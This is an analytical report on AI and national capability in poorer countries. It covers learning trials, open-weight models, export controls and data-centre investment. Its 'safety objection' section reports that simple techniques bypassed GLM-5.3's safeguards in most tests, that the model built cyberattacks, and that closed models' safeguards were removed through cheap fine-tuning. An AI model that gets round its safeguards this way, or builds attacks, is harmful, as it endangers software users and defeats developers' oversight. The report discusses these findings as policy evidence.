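- *Unaided skill*: people do better after the tool has gone.
- *Skill with the tool*: people can do harder things with the tool than they could at first, because they have become better at directing and checking it.

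Capability here means only skill at working without AI or skill at using it. Someone who pastes a question into a chatbot and copies out the reply may get an excellent result, but gains neither skill, however often they do it. They would lose the improvement if the chatbot disappeared, whereas someone who had learned to do the work unaided would keep that skill. Skill at using AI survives a change of supplier, since a tax inspector who has learned to split up a difficult audit and catch a model's mistakes can do the same with another company's model. AI that improves work without building skill can still be worth paying for, as when it lets a clinic treat more patients.

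### A large gain that mostly disappeared

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an invented business problem. Participants read an email from a boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

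Among less educated participants, the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations, enough to move the median participant to about the 89th percentile. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. On these questions, the less educated participants' gain was only 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move the median participant to about the 57th percentile. More educated participants gained less from the assistant and had no clear advantage over their control group on the questions without AI.

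People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they made much effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard. The follow-up came immediately and covered the same problem, so it shows what people had understood about that case, but not whether they had become better at solving business problems.

### Pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

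School trials measure unaided skill more directly. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested an after-school programme in nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in 2024, pupils aged about 15 could attend two 90-minute English sessions a week. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while a teacher kept them on task.

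Afterwards, pupils who had won a place by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English on a paper test than those who had not. They also scored 0.21 higher in their school's English exam, which covered the whole year's work. These effects are large, since the median education trial in a low- or middle-income country raises test scores by about 0.10.

However, the other pupils got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 more hours of supervised English. Also, 36% of pupils with a place and 50% of those without missed the final test. De Simone and colleagues checked whether these absences could explain the result, and the effect stayed positive. But when they left out the largest school, the effect on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. They project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations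 from a full school year, which is a large extrapolation from six weeks.

A later trial in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of extra time by using the chatbot in ordinary lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google's LearnLM team and the education organisation Fab AI, covers 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. For about eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly maths periods, and the rest had normal lessons. Teachers in both groups had received the same training.

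The Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher in maths, which would move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical problems, and a ministry expanding the scheme would have to pay for similar help.

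### What happens when people ask for answers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from an older model, GPT-4. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey as they practised maths. Some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some a version that gave hints instead of answers, and others only their usual books and notes.

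According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils who used a plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test. Pupils who used a tutor version solved 127% more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test than those without AI. The trial would have appeared successful if it had measured only assisted work.

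PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most pupils with the plain chatbot asked it for the answer, and that it was right only 51% of the time. A newer trial suggests that wrong answers do not fully explain the harm, so it may persist even though current models rarely get school maths wrong. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems and an assistant that ran on GPT-5. The assistant had the correct solutions in advance, so bad answers could not explain any harm.

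In the better-controlled of two fraction experiments, which had 585 participants in its final sample, people did 11 problems with or without an AI assistant and then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so their choice may not have caused this difference. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers, and those with the assistant lost it without warning, so irritation may explain some of the AI group's lower score.

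Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger loss among people learning a skill for work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used, and gave half of them a GPT-4o assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The assistant did not make the programmers significantly faster on average. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

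In contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped students learn (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026). They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test that day and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later result is less certain. Contractor and Reyes also calculate an average gain of 0.19 across 14 other trials.

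Almost everyone in their experiment used the full time, so students who saved time on writing spent more of it reading, whereas a student at home can stop when the essay is finished. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which AI users lost marks in exams mainly if they were among the fastest to finish their homework. Users who took as long as other pupils did just as well.

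### What made a tool teach

How people are required to use a model seems to matter more than the model itself. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues used a free chatbot and wrote opening prompts that told it to act as a tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced the topic, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, then led a class discussion. In each pair, one pupil typed while the other took notes and helped think of questions. Conversations where pupils mainly wanted direct answers made up 5% of the total by volume. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave solutions in 2%.

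Contractor and Reyes also review six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards using the same tool as a tutor, for example by telling it to withhold answers or making learners take notes. Later test scores rose in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

But pupils may stop using a tool that withholds answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 schools in Tennessee that used Khanmigo, a maths tutor set up to coach pupils, for two years. Pupils with access gained only about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. They largely stopped using the tutor when it wouldn't give them answers, according to EdWorkingPapers, which published the study. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is getting pupils to use the tutor.

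Teachers may therefore be the hardest part of the Sierra Leone design to replace. They wrote the lessons and kept the pupils working, and their classes used Gemini for about 25% longer than Google had asked. If a government hands out chatbot accounts without lessons built around them, its pupils are closer to the plain-chatbot group in Turkey.

### Who benefits most

In both African school trials, pupils who started ahead learned more. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation of prior maths skill. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Nigerian pupils from better-off homes also gained more, possibly because some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. In Argentina, less educated adults gained more, but mostly in work done with AI assistance.

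Whether AI helped Kenyan business owners seems to have depended on how successful they already were. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 people who ran small businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food shops. Half got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the others got standard business guides. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that 80% of the participants had never used generative AI before.

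Otis and colleagues found that an AI adviser had no clear average effect on business owners' revenue and profit. In the final published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been weaker did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been stronger may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but owners of weaker businesses were especially likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertisements. Owners of stronger businesses chose suggestions that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent.

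A newer model might give better advice than the one used in the 2023 trial, but it would still lack the information a shop owner has about the neighborhood. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. That trial could show whether newer tools help weaker businesses.

Of these studies, the Kenyan trial also comes closest to measuring skill with the tool, but it measured results only while the adviser was available. The Nigerian pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on multiple-choice questions about AI, but answering such questions is different from using AI well. A direct test would let one group use AI for several months, then give that group and a group of beginners the same model and a hard task. If the experienced users did better, they would have learned something about using AI that they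 could take to another supplier.

### Who delegates whole tasks

Usage data from AI companies covers far more people than any trial. Anthropic measures adoption by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 2% of that population and 1% of the use scores 0.5. According to Anthropic's brief on India, the country accounted for 5.8% of Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States but low for a country with more than a sixth of the world's people.

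Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 found that people in low-adoption countries were more likely to delegate complete tasks to Claude. Those in high-adoption countries more often used it to learn or worked back and forth with it. The difference remained after Anthropic adjusted for the mix of tasks, though that mix could explain some of it, since coding made up over half of India's use and about a third of the world's.

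Even combined with the trials, these data can't show that people in poorer countries are learning less from AI, because they describe conversations and not what users could do before or afterwards. Delegating an essay may keep a student from learning what it was meant to teach, but an expert loses little by delegating a dull job. Early users in a low-adoption country are also probably unusual, and the figures leave out everyone who uses a different chatbot. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) adds a survey about how users think AI is changing their work. This is useful, but people judge their own learning badly. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect.

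### Does it matter if people lose a skill?

Calculators have made most people worse at mental arithmetic, and few of them mind. If AI is always available, a programmer who can't find errors without it may have lost nothing important and can spend the time saved on something else. This seems right for many skills. A farmer who wants to know why her maize leaves are yellow, for example, doesn't need to become a plant scientist.

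The argument depends on secure access, however. People own their calculators, but a foreign supplier can withdraw an AI model they rent, as happened in June 2026. The ability to work without AI matters most where there is no close substitute, or where even a short interruption is dangerous, such as when a nurse has to calculate a dose.

People also need some skill to supervise the tool. Shen and Tamkin worry that beginners who rely on AI will never learn to find its errors. This concern should fade for routine work as models make fewer mistakes. It will last longer for decisions like those of the Kenyan owners, where the advice was often reasonable in general but wrong for the particular shop.

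The calculator comparison also fits adults better than children. An accountant who stops doing sums by hand already knows what a sensible total looks like, but a pupil who has never done them may not.

### From better users to a more capable country

If Google withdrew Gemini from the schools in Sierra Leone, the pupils would keep the maths they had learned, and the teachers would keep the new ways of explaining familiar topics that they said they had learned from Gemini. But next year's pupils would get no lessons with it. The school system would have come to rely on the model even though everyone in it had gained.

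Individual gains may also come at somebody else's expense. If a Kenyan café owner earns 15% more by attracting customers from the café next door, the country is no richer. Cruces and colleagues likewise note that AI's wider effects depend on factors outside their experiment, such as how employers divide up work and who gets access.

Widespread use also does not produce the other levels of capability. A country could have a million people who use chatbots well and nobody who can keep a model running on a local server. People who do acquire scarce skills may emigrate, find no employer who wants them, or have no colleagues who can understand what they have learned.

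The organisation that studies how people use a tool may learn as much as the users. Google and Fab AI recorded and analysed 113,344 messages between Gemini and pupils in Sierra Leone, and learned what pupils asked and how well the model taught. If the education ministry's staff did that analysis, they could build an evaluation set from it and would depend less on Google's judgement of the next model.

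## Open-weight models

If the classes in Sierra Leone had used an open-weight model instead of Gemini, the schools could keep using their own copy without the developer's help, even after the developer stopped offering the model. They would need a computer with enough memory and somebody who could keep the model working.

### What a download contains

The weights come as a set of large files, along with a few small ones that include a description of how the model's layers fit together and the table it uses to split text into tokens. Free software loads these files and runs the model. A ministry with the files has a copy of the model itself, and nothing the developer does later will change how that copy behaves.

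Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data and code. Dong and colleagues note that outsiders can therefore use such a model but can't properly scrutinise it. Developers also withhold what they learned from failed attempts. A laboratory abandons many data mixtures and settings before it finds a combination that works, and the finished weights contain no record of them. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights, which gives learners much more to study.

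A downloaded model is therefore a little like the Soviet furnace at Tangshan, which arrived without anyone to explain it. But engineers can experiment far more freely on a model than on a furnace, because if they ruin one copy, they can start again from the original.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. The calculation is simple:

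memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Many developers release their models at 16 bits per parameter. Users can then round the parameters to fewer bits, a step called quantization, which saves memory but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What holds the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
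| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A good laptop |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Ten chips with 141 GB each |

These figures cover only the weights. The computer also needs memory for conversations in progress, and more of it for long documents or many simultaneous users.

The largest model in the table is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, says the weights are in MXFP4, a four-bit format. Moonshot trained the model to tolerate rounding to four bits, so the 1.4 terabytes already include the saving that other models get from quantization. The true figure is slightly higher because every 32 parameters in MXFP4 share an eight-bit scaling factor. If all the weights use the format, they take up about 1.49 terabytes and need eleven of those chips.

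Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4%, to process each token. Most of the model consists of 896 smaller networks called experts, and the model selects 16 of them at a time. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts. In practice, Kimi K3 needs a specialised data-centre server.

Most researchers use much smaller models. In Dong and colleagues' survey of language-technology papers, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of the mentions of open-weight models whose size was known. A few institutions accounted for most use of models above 70 billion parameters. A country's GDP per person was 20 to 33% higher, depending on the year, for each additional ten percentage points of its papers that used open weights. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that giving the weights away does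 not remove the advantage of having money for hardware and engineers.

### What a local team can do

A hospital that runs a 27-billion-parameter model in its own building can keep patients' records there and keep using the version it tested for as long as it likes. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run quantized models on consumer hardware, so a competent programmer can have one working in an afternoon. Serving hundreds of clinics at once is harder, because somebody has to divide the work between machines, fix security holes and notice when the answers get worse. People who do this job for a year reach the "run" level of capability and get the practical experience that UNCTAD found scarce in 1976.

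Compressing a model is also mostly a run-level skill. The team rounds the weights until the model fits the computers it can afford, then uses its evaluation set to find out what the model has lost. It should test in the languages its users speak, because compression could seriously damage a model's Chichewa even if the model still scores well in English.

Fine-tuning takes a team to the adapt level. Changing every parameter needs much more memory than running the model, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each one. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or 432 gigabytes for a 27-billion-parameter model. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original grid of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

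*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

Suppose *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. If *B* has only 16 columns and *A* only 16 rows, the team trains just 128,000 numbers, 0.8% of the original, and one good graphics card may be enough. The team gets a small file that it can copy and share, subject to the model's licence. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API don't get such a file. However, the file works only with the model it was made for, and the team has to repeat the training when it moves to a newer model, so its training examples are worth more than the file.

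To teach a model a new language, a team usually has to go beyond fine-tuning and continue the original training on billions of tokens of local text, which it must first find and clean. It may also have to extend the token table, since a table designed mainly for English can split a single Khmer word into many pieces, which slows the model. This work falls between adapting a model and training one from scratch. The engineers learn to manage long training runs on many chips and to recover when a run goes wrong, but most of the model's general ability still comes from the original developer's training.

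A team can inspect an open-weight model more closely than an API allows. It can record the model's internal activity, see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and run as many tests as it wants without the supplier watching. This work requires skills close to those needed to train a model. Inspection still won't show a regulator whose documents the developer trained on.

### SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI

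Singapore started by training its own models and then switched to adapting foreign ones. In 2023 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released the first SEA-LION models, which had 3 and 7 billion parameters. It had trained them from scratch for Southeast Asian languages. It based the next generation, in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3, and later versions on Google's Gemma models. In late 2025 it released one based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

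For the version based on Gemma 2, AI Singapore continued training a 9-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens in eleven languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. That is about 2.5% of the roughly 8 trillion tokens Google used to train the original. AI Singapore's model scored higher than Google's on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore helped create those tests, so the result warrants some caution, but AI Singapore can also use them to compare possible replacements whenever a new model comes out.

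Singapore moved down the four-level scale from "train" to "adapt". This doesn't seem like a loss, because the engineers kept their text collections, their tests and their experience of training a model, and could offer users a better product than before. They also moved between three foreign suppliers in about two years, which is good evidence that they don't depend heavily on any one of them, though they still need someone to keep releasing good weights.

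The first versions of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI were built on SEA-LION models, which were themselves based on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and were trained further on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. The telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison and the technology company GoTo developed Sahabat-AI with AI Singapore and launched it in November 2024. Working with AI Singapore probably made the technology gap easier to cross, because the Indonesian engineers learned from people who had recently solved a similar problem with similar resources. Few of them would have got such help from Google or Meta.

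Test scores don't show whether anyone uses these models. Sahabat-AI has an advantage in reaching users because its two sponsors already have millions of customers. But the big general-purpose models are also getting better at Indonesian, and each new one could make the local version unnecessary. A government should compare them on its own questions before it pays for another round of training. SEA-LION shows what a small country can do, but it is a weaker guide for poor countries because Singapore is rich.

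### How far open models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

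Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model is released. A government that relies on open weights as its fallback should therefore plan for the lag just before a new release, when it is longest.

Other measures mostly give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on general capability between January and May 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its October estimate for cybersecurity was six to seven months. The lag also seems to be longer on benchmarks whose questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on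 a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

The gap between open-weight and closed models also seems larger on long tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart, when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the best closed models did well at coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

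None of this matters for much of a government's work. If a model was good enough in June to sort letters or answer questions about vehicle licences, an equally good open-weight model is good enough in December. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly through repetitive automation of this kind. In the earlier formula for yearly exposure, *v* is small for these tasks, but it could be large for a team defending a power grid against attackers who have newer models.

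All of these comparisons involve the biggest open-weight models, which few institutions in poor countries can run. A team with one good computer is further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed it by a year or less. If that still holds, such a team can run a model comparable to the best of late 2025, which were much more capable than the GPT-4 that Nigerian pupils used in 2024.

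### Who controls the next release

Developers don't have to keep releasing weights, and a country that has built its services around open weights has no contract that entitles it to the next model. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model through its own API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise, but it could have waited a year or changed the licence.

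Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, which exposes their users to decisions made in both Beijing and Washington. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that American officials considered several restrictions in 2025. One proposal would have put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, effectively cutting off American access without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but the success of Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban in July 2026.

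The administration had not imposed one by the autumn. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration's framework for frontier models states that it does not restrict open models after their release, although officials were separately negotiating limits on Chinese models. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. China could also restrict supply. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was considering controls on model weights.

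A slower supply of new models now looks more likely than a ban on downloading them. New American rules limit Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distil. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures are delaying Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a new Kimi model again started 64 days behind and no other developer overtook it, it would be about eight months behind after six months and about fourteen months behind after twelve.

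Nvidia, Palantir and Meta were among the companies that signed an open letter in July against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories argued that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems. Since Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, a country that loses access to new Chinese models also has an American alternative about three months behind them.

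Hosting creates another kind of dependence. Few institutions can run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most users will rent it from a cloud company and become API customers again. Unlike Claude's customers, however, a ministry that falls out with one host can move to another and keep the same model, because any company with the hardware can host Kimi K3 if the licence allows it. That protection is weaker if all the hosts are American, because the proposed liability rule would have affected all of them at once.

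Nobody can take back a copy that is already on a local disk. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The June directive made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 everywhere, but no similar order could disable a model running on a ministry's own computers. Even Kimi K3 fits on a portable hard drive. But the drive is of little use without a computer that can run the model, so a small model that the ministry's staff run every week is a more dependable fallback than a huge one kept in storage. The stored model will also lack information about later laws or medicines unless the staff supply it.

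### The safety objection

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, so ministries and criminals alike can keep using the model. A company that offers a model through an API can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. When the weights are public, users can remove the model's safeguards and the developer can't stop them.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in 2026, has made this concern more urgent. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn Firefox security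 fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, gives the main reply in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). People had warned of disaster if a model as capable as Claude Mythos became freely available. GLM-5.3 reached that level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of much change. Lambert expects more attacks, but thinks open models speed up an existing trend and also help defenders find flaws. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step, and that the attacker in the Firefox example would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October made him "nervous" about his position, but he largely kept to it.

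Gomes adds that restrictions could push users towards unsupervised providers. He also notes that researchers have removed safeguards from closed models through the suppliers' own fine-tuning services, in one case with ten examples and for less than $0.20. This weakens the contrast between open and closed models, but the supplier of a closed model can still withdraw an altered version if it discovers the problem.

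A few months of experience can't settle the argument, and a more capable model might cause a different kind of harm. The answer matters especially to poor countries, which gain a lot from free models but may be slow to fix their software when attacks increase. The objection is strongest against releasing new frontier models. It is much weaker against helping a university train a small model in Javanese when anyone can already download that model, since this gives attackers almost nothing new.

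## Local data centres and computing power

A model as large as Kimi K3 needs a specialised server, which few institutions in poor countries have. Some governments therefore try to bring a data centre into the country. How much this reduces their dependence turns on who controls three things:

- *Location*: whose territory the machines stand on, and so whose laws and courts can reach them.
- *Operation*: who runs and repairs the machines and decides who may use them.
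- *Supply*: who makes the chips and the software.

A country can easily host computing power without controlling its operation or supply. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a supercomputer that G42, a state-owned technology group from the United Arab Emirates, agreed in February 2026 to set up in India. Its data will have to stay in India under Indian rules, but the money is Emirati, the chips are American, and the expertise comes from both countries. India will control the machine's operation only if its own engineers take over running it, and it won't control supply at all.

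The withdrawal test gives a different result for each kind of control. If a chip maker stops selling to a country, the installed chips keep working for years, though they fall behind newer ones. If a foreign operator leaves and takes its staff and passwords, the machines may be useless the next day. Hosting the machines and running them locally can be enough to avoid a sudden loss, as it was when IBM left India. A country that only owns the land under the machines also misses out on what people learn by running them.

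### Data centres as foreign investment

Data centres have become one of the main forms of foreign investment. In January 2026, UNCTAD's *Global Investment Trends Monitor, No. 50* valued the data-centre projects announced in 2025 at more than $270 billion. That was over a fifth of the value of all greenfield projects, in which a company builds something new abroad instead of buying an existing business.

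The largest projects in developing countries include a $14.5 billion project in India by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and a $40.6 billion project in Brazil by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026*. The ByteDance project made up nearly 60% of the greenfield investment announced in Brazil that year. These figures are estimates of future spending, and companies can shrink or abandon a project after announcing it.

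Poorer countries get little of this money. UNCTAD found that the least developed and lower-middle-income countries together attract barely 10% of projects in the sectors it calls strategic, which include AI, chips and clean energy, compared with over 20% in other industries. It also warns that data centres may be drawing finance away from other infrastructure. A new data centre does little for people who are offline, and investment in basic internet connections has stagnated or fallen in many developing regions.

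According to UNCTAD's investment monitor, data-centre projects "generate limited spillovers". This is plausible, because a data centre imports its most expensive parts and employs few people. Much of what it does buy locally, such as security and cleaning, demands little of suppliers, like the cardboard boxes bought in Guadalajara. Some purchases demand more. For example, an electrical contractor that learns to build backup power to a data centre's standards could sell the same skill to hospitals. Researchers have apparently not yet traced data centres' purchases as they did those of multinationals in Costa Rica, so nobody knows how common this is.

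### Jobs, taxes, power and water

Most of the evidence on local effects comes from rich countries, and it varies with who produced it. Food & Water Watch, an American campaign group, calculates in *Artificial Jobs* that data centres in Virginia have created one direct permanent job for every $54 million invested since 2020, compared with one for every $322,000 for other projects in the state. When the group also counted jobs at other businesses and extended the period back to 1998, the figure for data centres fell to $7.8 million.

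Other sources give lower figures for investment per job, but they are still high. Gigafact's *Do data centers have low rates of permanent job creation* (2026) cites a $576 million project in Iowa that had to create only 31 jobs, or one for every $18.6 million. Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* reports that Meta's Nebraska site cost more than $2.5 billion and created over 300 operations jobs, which works out at about $8 million per job. Even the Australian industry's own estimate, examined in The Sydney Morning Herald's *$3.1m per job* (2026), is $3.1 million per permanent job, presumably in Australian dollars. ByteDance's Brazilian project would create about 4,900 permanent jobs at the Nebraska site's rate and about 750 at Virginia's recent rate.

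Building a data centre temporarily employs far more people than running one. The American builders' association AGC cites a study finding that data centres supported nearly 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, mostly through construction and its indirect effects. Those jobs last only if building continues, as it has in Virginia for decades. A small country that hosts one data centre will not sustain them.

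Because data centres create so few permanent jobs, the host's main gain may be tax revenue, which governments often give up to attract the project. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* puts the cost of Virginia's sales-tax exemption at $1.6 billion in the 2025 financial year, and notes that these incentives may subsidise data centres that companies would have built anyway. By contrast, AGC cites an estimate that a mid-sized facility in Ohio could generate around $84 million a year in taxes at its peak.

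Electricity can cost the host more than it expects. Donnelly's *What are the actual employment effects of data centres?* cites a Brookings finding that power supply costs rose from about $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion on the PJM grid, which serves about 65 million Americans. That is roughly $190 more per person, although data centres were not the only cause. A large customer can also help pay for new power stations, and Alphabet's Indian project includes renewable energy. The host needs the new supply in place before the machines arrive.

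Many data centres evaporate water to keep their chips cool. Designs that recirculate the coolant use much less water but usually need more electricity, so the choice between them is difficult for a dry country with frequent blackouts.

### The Olkaria project in Kenya

In May 2024, Kenya's President William Ruto announced that Microsoft and G42 would invest $1 billion in a data centre at Olkaria, about 100 kilometres from Nairobi. Geothermal plants there produce steady electricity from underground heat. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that the companies planned to open it by May 2026 and sell Microsoft's Azure cloud services to government and business.

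The plan gave Kenya control of little beyond the location. *From blooms to bytes* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that the Kenya Electricity Generating Company owned the site, while G42 typically led on infrastructure and Microsoft provided the cloud platform. The Kenyan website Khusoko reports that American officials' concerns about G42's ties to China delayed security clearance for the advanced chips. The project therefore depended on US government decisions even before construction began.

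Funding was another obstacle. Kenya's technology ministry asked the Treasury for money in 2025, but the Treasury did not approve the request. Microsoft also wanted Kenyan public bodies to commit to buying a set amount of computing every year. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* reports that talks broke down when the government would not promise as much as Microsoft wanted.

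Ruto later blamed a lack of electricity. Tech Labari's *Kenya’s $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls* quotes him as saying that the data centre required 1,000 megawatts when the whole country had 3,000, so switching it on would mean cutting off half of Kenya. By his own figures, it would have needed a third of the country's power. An AI data centre of that size would cost tens of billions of dollars, so he was probably describing a much later stage than the $1 billion first phase. He was also trying to win support for a $38 billion infrastructure plan. Kenya does have a power shortage, but the purchase guarantee seems the more important obstacle to the first phase, because it would have made the government pay for computing that its ministries might not have needed.

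Nobody has formally cancelled the project. John Tanui, a senior Kenyan official, said it had "not failed or withdrawn" but that its scale needed more work, according to PC Gamer's *We would need to shut off power for half the country*. In September 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project. A month later, Microsoft was reportedly closing its engineering operations in Nairobi as well (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*).

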